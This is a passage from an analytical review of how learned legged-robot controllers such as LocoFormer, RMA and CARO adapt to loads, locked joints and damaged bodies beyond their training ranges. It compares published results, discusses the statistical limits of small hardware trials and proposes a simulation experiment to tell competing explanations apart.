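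There is also no matching curve for the original ranges. If practice helped just as much there, the policy would have kept its full ability to adapt at the doubled ranges. A smaller improvement at the doubled ranges would suggest that adaptation weakens outside the training ranges, although the original ranges are easier and leave less room for improvement. Without the oracle's score on the same robots, we also can't tell how much of the remaining failure a policy could have avoided.

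### Locked knees, stilts and missing calves

The researchers ran LocoFormer on four physical Unitree robots, then altered some of them. Two were humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two were four-legged, the Go2 and the Go2-W, which has wheels for feet. The right-hand column below is inferred from the researchers' description of training.

| Change | Reported result | Related training |
|---|---|---|
| One knee of the Go2 locked while walking | tipped forwards, then walked on three legs after 2–3 s | widely varied joint limits, but no three-legged robots |
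| Go2 started upright on its hind legs | fell, then walked steadily in the third trial | two-legged robots |
| Wheels disabled while rolling | changed to walking, and back to rolling once the wheels worked | wheeled robots and legged robots |
| Extra mass attached | adjusted its gait and kept its balance | varied mass |
| Stilts on the legs | a few unsteady steps, then steady walking | shorter legs relative to the body |
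| Calves cut off | stepped in place, then walked after 7–8 s | no such robots |

Neither the paper nor Skild AI's own account of the demonstrations, *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), gives the added weight, the length of the stilts or the number of trials, so it is unclear how often each recovery succeeds. The duration of the slowest recovery is also unclear because the paper's text gives seven to eight seconds for the robot without calves, while a caption gives "tens of seconds".

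The locked knee is the hardest case to classify. Liu and colleagues say it was "not a part of training", and three-legged robots are outside their generator's design space. But they also describe large variations in joint limits, and a knee that can move only two or three degrees is almost locked. The demonstration was close to the training conditions if the narrowest range in training was a tenth of the normal one, but far from them if it was 70%. The appendix doesn't give the range, so either is possible.

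The sudden change was arguably less familiar to the policy than the locked knee itself. According to the *LocoFormer* project page, each robot's shape and properties such as its centre of mass stayed fixed throughout a training episode. A sudden lock therefore leaves the policy with a history that covers two different robots. Three seconds after the lock, more than two of the 5.1 seconds of history it can access directly still come from the intact Go2. By contrast, RMA's training and the fault training in *Saving the Limping* both included changes partway through an episode.

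According to the project page, this fixed training is part of the reason LocoFormer may fail to adapt quickly enough to a sudden disturbance with some difficult bodies, causing the robot to fall. It can then use its memory of the failure to adapt in a new trial. Adapting after a fall works in a laboratory where someone can set the robot upright again, but it is less useful on a staircase.

The wheel demonstration looks most like switching between learned behaviours. LocoFormer had trained on both rolling and walking robots, and a Go2-W is more like a walking robot when its wheels no longer drive it. It is uncertain whether the wheels were locked, because the researchers set the wheels' control gains to zero, which would normally leave a motor limp. The return to rolling still supports this reading, because a policy that had merely become cautious would probably have kept walking.

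The result of starting the Go2 on its hind legs has a similar explanation. Skild AI reports that the policy moved the robot like a small humanoid, although it had no ankle motors and stood on points instead of broad feet. The policy started from what it had learned on the most similar training bodies and adapted over two falls. This is consistent with indirect coverage combined with adaptation, and the improvement between trials is better evidence for that explanation than a single successful walk would be.

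LocoFormer's adaptation to stilts and missing calves is harder to explain by similarity to its training conditions. Liu and colleagues say that the stilts made the legs much longer relative to the body than any in training. The robot without calves had lost four joints and eventually moved by swinging its thighs widely. The company reports that a controller trained for a single robot flipped over with the same damage. That comparison shows the value of LocoFormer's whole design, including its 100,000 training bodies, so it can't isolate the effect of memory. A better test of memory would compare LocoFormer with a copy whose memory the researchers kept clearing.

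### Independent evidence

The researchers' employer, Skild AI, has a direct interest in these claims. Its co-founder and chief executive, Deepak Pathak, is one of the paper's three authors. He says in The Robot Report that the company's product can control robots it has never trained on and adapt in real time to extreme changes. The paper passed peer review for the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning, where it was a finalist for the best paper award, but reviewers don't normally repeat hardware trials.

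No independent test of the trained policy seems to have appeared by October 2026. An open-source version on PyPI, a repository of Python software, is marked as work in progress. Li and colleagues got a weak result from a policy modelled on LocoFormer, but that policy apparently had a memory much shorter than 18 seconds, so the result is little evidence about how an 18-second memory performs.

*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether a new kind of body is harder for a policy to handle than a new robot. The study trained one policy on two-, three- and four-legged robots. The policy receives a description of the robot's joints and masses and summarizes recent motion with a GRU. Because the policy has the description from the start, the study mainly tests how it responds to a new body, and the results depend less on how well it can identify that body.

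The four-legged robots used in training weighed between 11 and 52 kg. In simulation, the policy followed speed commands on the 70 kg B2 as well as it did on familiar robots, with an error of 0.124 m/s. On the 2.5 kg Solo12, the error was 0.254 m/s. Both robots are outside the training mass range, but the B2 weighs only 1.3 times as much as the heaviest training robot, while the Solo12 weighs less than a quarter as much as the lightest.

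New leg layouts gave mixed results. In another simulated comparison, the robot Raibo1 had an error of 0.188 m/s without its left hind leg, a layout included in training, and 0.484 m/s without its right hind leg, a new layout. The second error was higher than those of two complete robots that were also new to the policy, Hound (0.244 m/s) and Laikago (0.090 m/s). But Raibo2 with its right hind leg fixed in place, another new layout, had an error of 0.153 m/s.

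Oh and colleagues tested real robots and published trial counts, which the LocoFormer demonstrations lack. Each robot had to complete a 50 m outdoor route over slopes, steps and uneven ground. Four-legged robots succeeded in all 20 trials, and so did robots walking on three legs in trained layouts. An untrained three-legged layout succeeded in 7 of 10. All three failures would fall in the untrained group by chance only about 3% of the time. The robots usually recovered from slips, but failed when they didn't lift a foot high enough and it caught on a branch or a raised edge.

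The three-legged robots still carried the disabled leg with its joints locked, whereas training had removed the leg. The 20 successes therefore came on robots with a weight and shape the policy had not trained on, and this difference evidently mattered less than which leg was missing. Oh and colleagues conclude that their policy generalizes reliably only within the range of bodies covered in training. They propose generating more varied leg layouts, much as LocoFormer's training already varies its robots.

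## What the cases share and where they differ

The experiments use different robots, tasks and definitions of success, so their results can't be ranked against each other. The table below shows what each test changed and what the researchers compared. Percentages are success rates unless marked otherwise, and an "untrained effect" is a physical change that never occurred in training.

| Case | Quantity changed | Trained range | Tested value | Kind of test | With adaptation | Without adaptation | Trials | Where |
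|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, RMA | six quantities at once | e.g. load 0 to 6 kg | e.g. load up to 7 kg | beyond range, mostly slightly | 73.5% | 62.4% | 3,000 per policy | simulation |
| A1, RMA | load | 0 to 6 kg | 12 kg | beyond range | "high", no figure | stalled upright (module off) | up to 5 | hardware |
| Lite3, RMA and CARO | load, mostly on new terrain | −1 to 3 kg | 8.4 kg | beyond range | 84.6% and 87.4% | 1.0% | 5,120 per policy | simulation |
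| Lite3, RMA and CARO | load, mostly on new terrain | −1 to 3 kg | 11.2 kg | beyond range | 36.4% and 64.5% | 0% | 5,120 per policy | simulation |
| Lite3, CARO | load | −1 to 3 kg | raised in 0.5 kg steps | beyond range | walked with 8.5 kg | failed at 6.5 kg | not reported | hardware |
| Go1, RINA | position of load | centred | up to 9 cm off centre | beyond range | speed error 0.101 m/s | speed error 0.124 m/s | about a minute per condition | hardware |
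| TRON 1, RMA | load | −1 to 20 kg | 15 kg | inside range | 70.0% | 0% (crouched) | 3 training runs | simulation |
| TRON 1, retrained | load | −1 to 3 kg | 15 kg | beyond range | 4 of 5, after retraining | failed every trial | 5 | hardware |
| ANYmal | ground | rigid | mud, snow, vegetation | untrained effect | no failures | no learned baseline | not reported | hardware |
| A1, no fault training | joint | all joints working | locked calf | untrained effect | survived 5% of 20 s | not tested | not reported | hardware |
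| Six-legged robot | leg | intact | one leg removed | untrained effect | stayed near its path | clearly worse | not reported | hardware |
| Go1, ROAM | front feet | normal feet | roller skates | untrained effect | 27.3 s, 1 fall | did not finish (one gait) | 3 | hardware |
| LocoFormer | many quantities | not published | ranges doubled | beyond range | survival rose with practice | same policy before practice | 50,000 per practice time | simulation |

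Only the main RMA test and the two Lite3 sweeps combine conditions outside the training range, thousands of runs, and a comparison policy trained without adaptation. All three are simulations. Hardware tests usually lack either the fair baseline or the trial count.

Adaptation worked best with loads and worst with the locked calf. A good explanation of the successes should also account for that failure.

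A robot's success outside its training ranges has four possible explanations. The networks may extend smoothly beyond their training data, training may have covered the new condition indirectly, the policy may be robust without adaptation, or the robot may have had spare motor capacity. More than one may apply to the same test.

### Smooth extension

A heavier load makes a standing leg give way in proportion to the total weight, and ReLU networks continue in straight lines outside their training data. A module that tracks loads correctly up to 6 kg might therefore carry on correctly to 12. Xu and colleagues prove how fast the straight line sets in. For an input at distance $t$ from the origin in direction $v$, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant $\beta_v$:

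$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\epsilon\qquad\text{once } t \text{ is of order } 1/\epsilon$$

Halving the remaining deviation from a straight line takes roughly twice the distance, but the line can have the wrong slope. The proof that the slope is right requires a linear target and training data in every direction from the origin. In the experiments, errors grew much larger when one input stayed constant throughout training or when several inputs always had the same sign.

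A payload range of 0 to 6 kg includes no negative values. Subtracting the average from the inputs before training gives them both signs, but no rescaling helps with a quantity that never varied. RMA's adaptation module is further from meeting the theorem's condition. A joint can't move far in the hundredth of a second between readings, so real histories fill only a small part of the module's 2,100-dimensional input space. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the module extrapolates correctly, even under a load whose effect is linear.

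Another of their ideas fits the robot results better. They argue that a network extrapolates well when its designers build the nonlinear part of a task into the architecture or the inputs, so that the network only has to learn a nearly linear remainder. Their evidence comes from graph problems, such as finding shortest paths, and from predicting the motion of interacting bodies. CARO does something similar for legged robots. Its observer supplies the inertia and gravity terms that RMA's module has to learn from examples.

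CARO's 28-point lead at 11.2 kg is what this hypothesis predicts, though the result comes from one trained copy of each policy. The foot-path formula is a second example. It still produced sensible steps at twice its trained clearance, and its designers had supplied the nonlinear part themselves.

The locked calf isn't evidence against smooth extension, because a locked joint isn't a larger value of anything varied in that policy's training. Later theory from Kang and colleagues does raise a doubt, since they found that network outputs drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. If that happened in these policies, a load estimate would level off instead of continuing to rise with the load. Their networks processed images and text, so the finding may not apply here. The robot studies can't settle the question, because none of the load studies published a latent recorded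 under a load beyond the training range.

### How much of the load results training already covered

Indirect coverage is easiest to check for loads, because the published ranges allow a rough count. The shortfall in joint angle used earlier to compare loads on the A1 is, for any standing robot, proportional to

$$D=\frac{W+m}{s\,g}$$

where $W$ is the robot's own weight in kilograms, $m$ the load, $s$ the motor strength and $g$ the position gain, both relative to normal. With normal motors and gains, $D$ is simply the total weight.

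The next table applies this to the published ranges from Kumar et al. and Yang et al., assuming that the simulator draws every value uniformly and independently, with one strength and one gain for the whole robot.

| Test | $D$ in the test | Largest $D$ in training | Training draws at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with 8 kg | 20.0 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| A1 with 12 kg | 24.0 | 22.0 | none |
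| Lite3 with 5.6 kg | 16.8 | 22.2 | 5.5% |
| Lite3 with 8.4 kg | 19.6 | 22.2 | 0.5% |
| Lite3 with 11.2 kg | 22.4 | 22.2 | none |

By this measure, RMA's 84.6% at 8.4 kg required no extrapolation, because about one training robot in 200 stood at least as low relative to its commands. The plain policy's collapse at the same load is consistent with this. A policy that can't distinguish those rare robots from the rest gains little in training from a gait that suits them, whereas an adaptive policy can learn one and use it only when needed. If so, the result depended on both training coverage and adaptation.

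To carry 11.2 kg on the Lite3 and 12 kg on the A1, the networks had to go beyond anything in training, but only by 1% and 9% respectively, much less than the payload figures imply. The calculation again leaves out inertia and separate values for each joint, both of which probably make the true overshoot larger.

Other cases give clearer support for indirect coverage. ANYmal's decoder represented vegetation as a backward force, and when a joint froze, ROAM often used a limp learned for a neighbouring joint. The locked calf is also consistent with indirect coverage, since ordinary variation in mass and friction includes nothing like a joint that does not respond to commands.

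The six-legged robot is harder to explain this way. Its adaptive and fixed models performed equally well on familiar floors, but only the adaptive one kept the robot near its path when a leg was missing, so having the right examples in training wasn't enough. Nobody outside the projects can judge whether the explanation fits the oiled sheet or LocoFormer's locked knee, because the sheet's friction and the narrowest joint limit used in training are unpublished.

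### Robustness without adaptation

Some policies tolerate unexpected conditions without estimating them. Xie and colleagues' Laikago kept its balance with a 10 kg load after training without randomization. The Lite3's plain policy must have succeeded in at least 60% of its runs on flat ground with a 5.6 kg load, nearly twice its trained maximum. In the main RMA test, the robust policy achieved 85% of RMA's success rate, so adaptation is not needed to explain most of RMA's success.

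Packer and colleagues provide the best general evidence for this view. In their benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning generalized better than two methods designed to improve generalization. One, EPOpt, trains only on the sampled environments where the policy does worst. The other, RL², gives the policy a recurrent network whose memory persists over several episodes in the same environment, so that it can learn what kind of environment it is in. EPOpt helped only with one algorithm, one network architecture and continuous actions.

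The poor 2018 result for RL² probably reflects how hard it was to train a memory at the time more than how useful one is. Packer and colleagues say that RL² was difficult to train and fell short on the same training budget. LocoFormer later used essentially the same scheme with a transformer, and it did far better on unfamiliar robots than a recurrent network did. RMA, also later, avoids the training difficulty by training its estimator on known answers.

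Their test design has held up better because every parameter in the "extreme" environments lies outside its training range. RMA's test ranges contain the training ranges, so its tests mix conditions from inside and outside them. Even so, each of the three parameters in the "extreme" environments is as likely to fall above its training range as below it, so only one combination in eight is on the harder side for all three.

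The Lite3 results at 8.4 kg are the clearest evidence that robustness isn't a full explanation, since the plain policy was trained with the same ranges and rewards but almost never succeeded. The outdoor walks of ANYmal and the A1 don't show whether robustness or adaptation was responsible, because no learned policy without adaptation walked the same ground. The A1's 12 kg trials don't show this either, because the only learned comparison was a policy deprived of an input it had trained with.

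### Spare motor capacity

Manufacturers rate payloads cautiously. Unitree's own controller carried more than the advertised 5 kg on the A1, and a model-based controller carried 16.5 kg in simulation. The 12 kg result may therefore be due more to the motors than to the policy.

Some reserve motor capacity is necessary, since no policy can carry a load that the motors can't hold. But reserve can't explain why one policy succeeds and another fails on the same robot. With 15 kg on TRON 1, Dai and colleagues measured an average power of 394 W for the narrow policy, which nearly always failed, and 88 W for the retrained policy, which nearly always succeeded. In the main RMA test, the average squared torque was 500 for RMA, 528 for the robust policy and 600 for AWR, the least successful. Stumbling and falling also use torque, so some of these differences result from failure. Still, the measurements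 show that a well-adapted gait can leave more of the motors' capacity free.

The load studies don't report how close each joint came to its torque limit, and it can be hard to tell from averages. A motor that spends half its time at a limit of 30 N·m and the other half idle has a root-mean-square torque of 21 N·m. Without peak values, a failure at 11.2 kg could mean that one knee motor saturated at every step or that the policy never commanded enough torque. Motor capacity also matters little on an oiled floor, where pushing harder may only make the foot slide.

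### True parameters and a poor response

A robot can walk badly even when its policy receives the right information. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) gives unusually clear evidence of this response gap. The study uses eight four-legged robots: three versions of ANYmal, four Unitree models and Boston Dynamics' Spot. It describes each robot with ten numbers, including leg lengths, hip spacing, total mass and motor torque relative to weight.

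The researchers withheld one robot at a time, trained on the other seven, then supplied the withheld robot's true description. They compared two ways of using that description. A direct policy takes it as an extra input. The Quadrupedal World Model (QWM) gives it to a learned dynamics model and trains a policy on that model's predictions. On the training robots, the two methods eventually performed about equally well. The table shows how many steps out of 1,000 each method lasted on the withheld robots, along with results for specialist policies trained on each robot.

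| Withheld robot | Direct policy | QWM | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D | 530 | 949 | 981 |
| Unitree Go1 | 602 | 974 | 996 |
| Unitree B2 | 337 | 925 | 961 |

The specialists' performance shows that the motors were adequate, and the direct policy had the true description of the body. The direct policy's shortfall therefore cannot be due to a physical limit or a wrong estimate of the body.

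The B2 is the outlier, heavier than the other robots and stronger for its weight. But the direct policy also did badly on the ANYmal-D and the Go1, although, according to the study, each of their features falls within the range of the remaining robots. A likely reason is that seven robots are very few for nine continuous features, so a robot can be within the range of every feature and still have a combination that training didn't cover. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so the training descriptions didn't vary at all in at least three directions. Xu and colleagues found large errors in that situation.

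QWM had the same seven robots. The study's explanation is that a robot's physics changes smoothly with its body, while the best way of walking may change abruptly, so physics is easier to carry over to a new robot. That is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because QWM's policy also receives a running summary of past motion, while the direct policy reacts to the current state.

The summary evidently matters. When the researchers introduced errors of up to 20% into the descriptions, QWM kept 71 to 82% of its steps and the direct policy kept 33 to 42%. When they cut every motor's torque by 20%, a change not included in training, QWM kept 75 to 80% and the direct policy kept 44 to 47%. QWM was using its recent motion to correct for the changed robot, which is online adaptation with fixed weights.

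No policy in the study had the true description and a memory but no dynamics model. Oh and colleagues' PolyMorph policy has that combination, and it followed speed commands on the B2 about as well as on familiar robots. It was trained on different bodies, so the two studies aren't a controlled comparison, but they do suggest that a policy that takes the description directly can control the B2.

The direct policy's failures also support the earlier doubt about treating RMA's Expert as an upper bound outside the training range.

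### What a handful of trials can establish

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent trial. It succeeds five times in a row with probability $p^5$, and the lower end of the 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which such a run becomes a 2.5% event:

$$p^5=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.48$$

A perfect score in five trials is thus compatible with a robot that fails half the time. The other intervals below also come from this exact method.

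| Result | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | CARO's landings from a platform | 29–100% |
| 4 of 5 | retrained TRON 1 with 15 kg | 28–99% |
| 5 of 5 | retrained TRON 1 on oil | 48–100% |
| 7 of 10 | PolyMorph with an untrained leg layout | 35–93% |
| 20 of 20 | QWM on the real ANYmal-D and Go1 | 83–100% |

Comparing two policies is harder still. With five trials each, one policy needs at least four more successes than the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. CARO's three landings against none for the plain policy aren't significant, because two equally good policies would split six trials that unevenly 10% of the time. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 75% one takes about 50 trials per policy. Small hardware tests can reveal drastic differences, but they can't rank two methods that both mostly work.

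Simulations avoid this problem, but their results can vary widely between training runs. RMA's 70.0% with 15 kg on TRON 1 is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points. A standard 95% confidence interval for that average is 70 plus or minus 64 points, which rules out almost no possible value. Testing the same three networks more times would hardly narrow it.

### A decisive test

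An experiment to separate the explanations would take little compute in simulation. Yang and colleagues trained each of their Lite3 policies in about four hours on a laptop. At that speed, training ten copies of each of six policies would take about ten days on one machine.

Three of the six policies are trained on narrow ranges and three on wide ones. In each set, one has no adaptation, one has learned adaptation and one is given the true parameters. All six should have the same rewards, network sizes and training time. The researchers would then change one quantity at a time, such as load, friction or motor strength, while keeping the others at their normal values and the ground flat. They would start inside the narrow range and continue in the harder direction until every policy fails. They should publish a score for each step and score posture separately, so that a stable crouch doesn't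 count as a fall again.

With $S$ for the success rate at a given load, the gaps follow by subtraction:

$$\text{estimation gap}=S_{\text{narrow, true}}-S_{\text{narrow, learned}}$$

$$\text{response gap}=S_{\text{best}}-S_{\text{narrow, true}}$$

$S_{\text{best}}$ is the higher of two scores, that of the wide policy given the true parameters and that of a specialist trained for that exact load. The specialist is worth the extra training because wide training ranges can make a policy cautious. If the specialist fails with its motors at their limits, the robot probably cannot carry the load.

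One weakness of the subtraction is that the encoder may turn an untrained load into a meaningless latent even when it is given the correct load value. Researchers can check this by searching directly for a latent that makes the narrow policy walk under that load. If they find one, the policy can respond and the encoder is at fault. AWR already performs this kind of search, and a constant load would be a fairer test of it than the RMA study was.

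Indirect coverage needs one more training run, with narrow ranges and with motor strength and gains fixed at normal. That removes the weak, soft-legged robots that may have stood in for heavy ones. None of the load studies reports such a run. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Smooth extension | The latent keeps changing with the load beyond the trained maximum, and success survives the removal of weak motors and soft gains. |
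| Indirect coverage | The latent under a heavy load matches that of lighter robots with weak motors, and success ends much earlier without them. |
| Robustness without adaptation | The policy without adaptation fails at about the same load as the adaptive one. |
| Spare motor capacity | Lowering the simulated torque limit lowers every policy's maximum load, and peak torques reach the limit just before failure. |

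Papers need to publish the latents, along with the peak torque and torque limit of every joint. A latent that changes with the load isn't enough to show that the gait adapts, since the change may not affect the policy's actions. Replaying the latent recorded at 6 kg while the robot carries 12 kg would show whether the difference affects the gait.

On the real robot, three loads would be enough: one inside the training range, one moderately beyond it and one near the simulated point of failure. The 12 kg robot would fall many times in fifty trials per policy at each load, so it would need a slack safety line that catches it without carrying its weight. Floor friction also needs to be measured. Dragging a weighted foot across an oiled sheet with a spring scale gives the coefficient in a minute.
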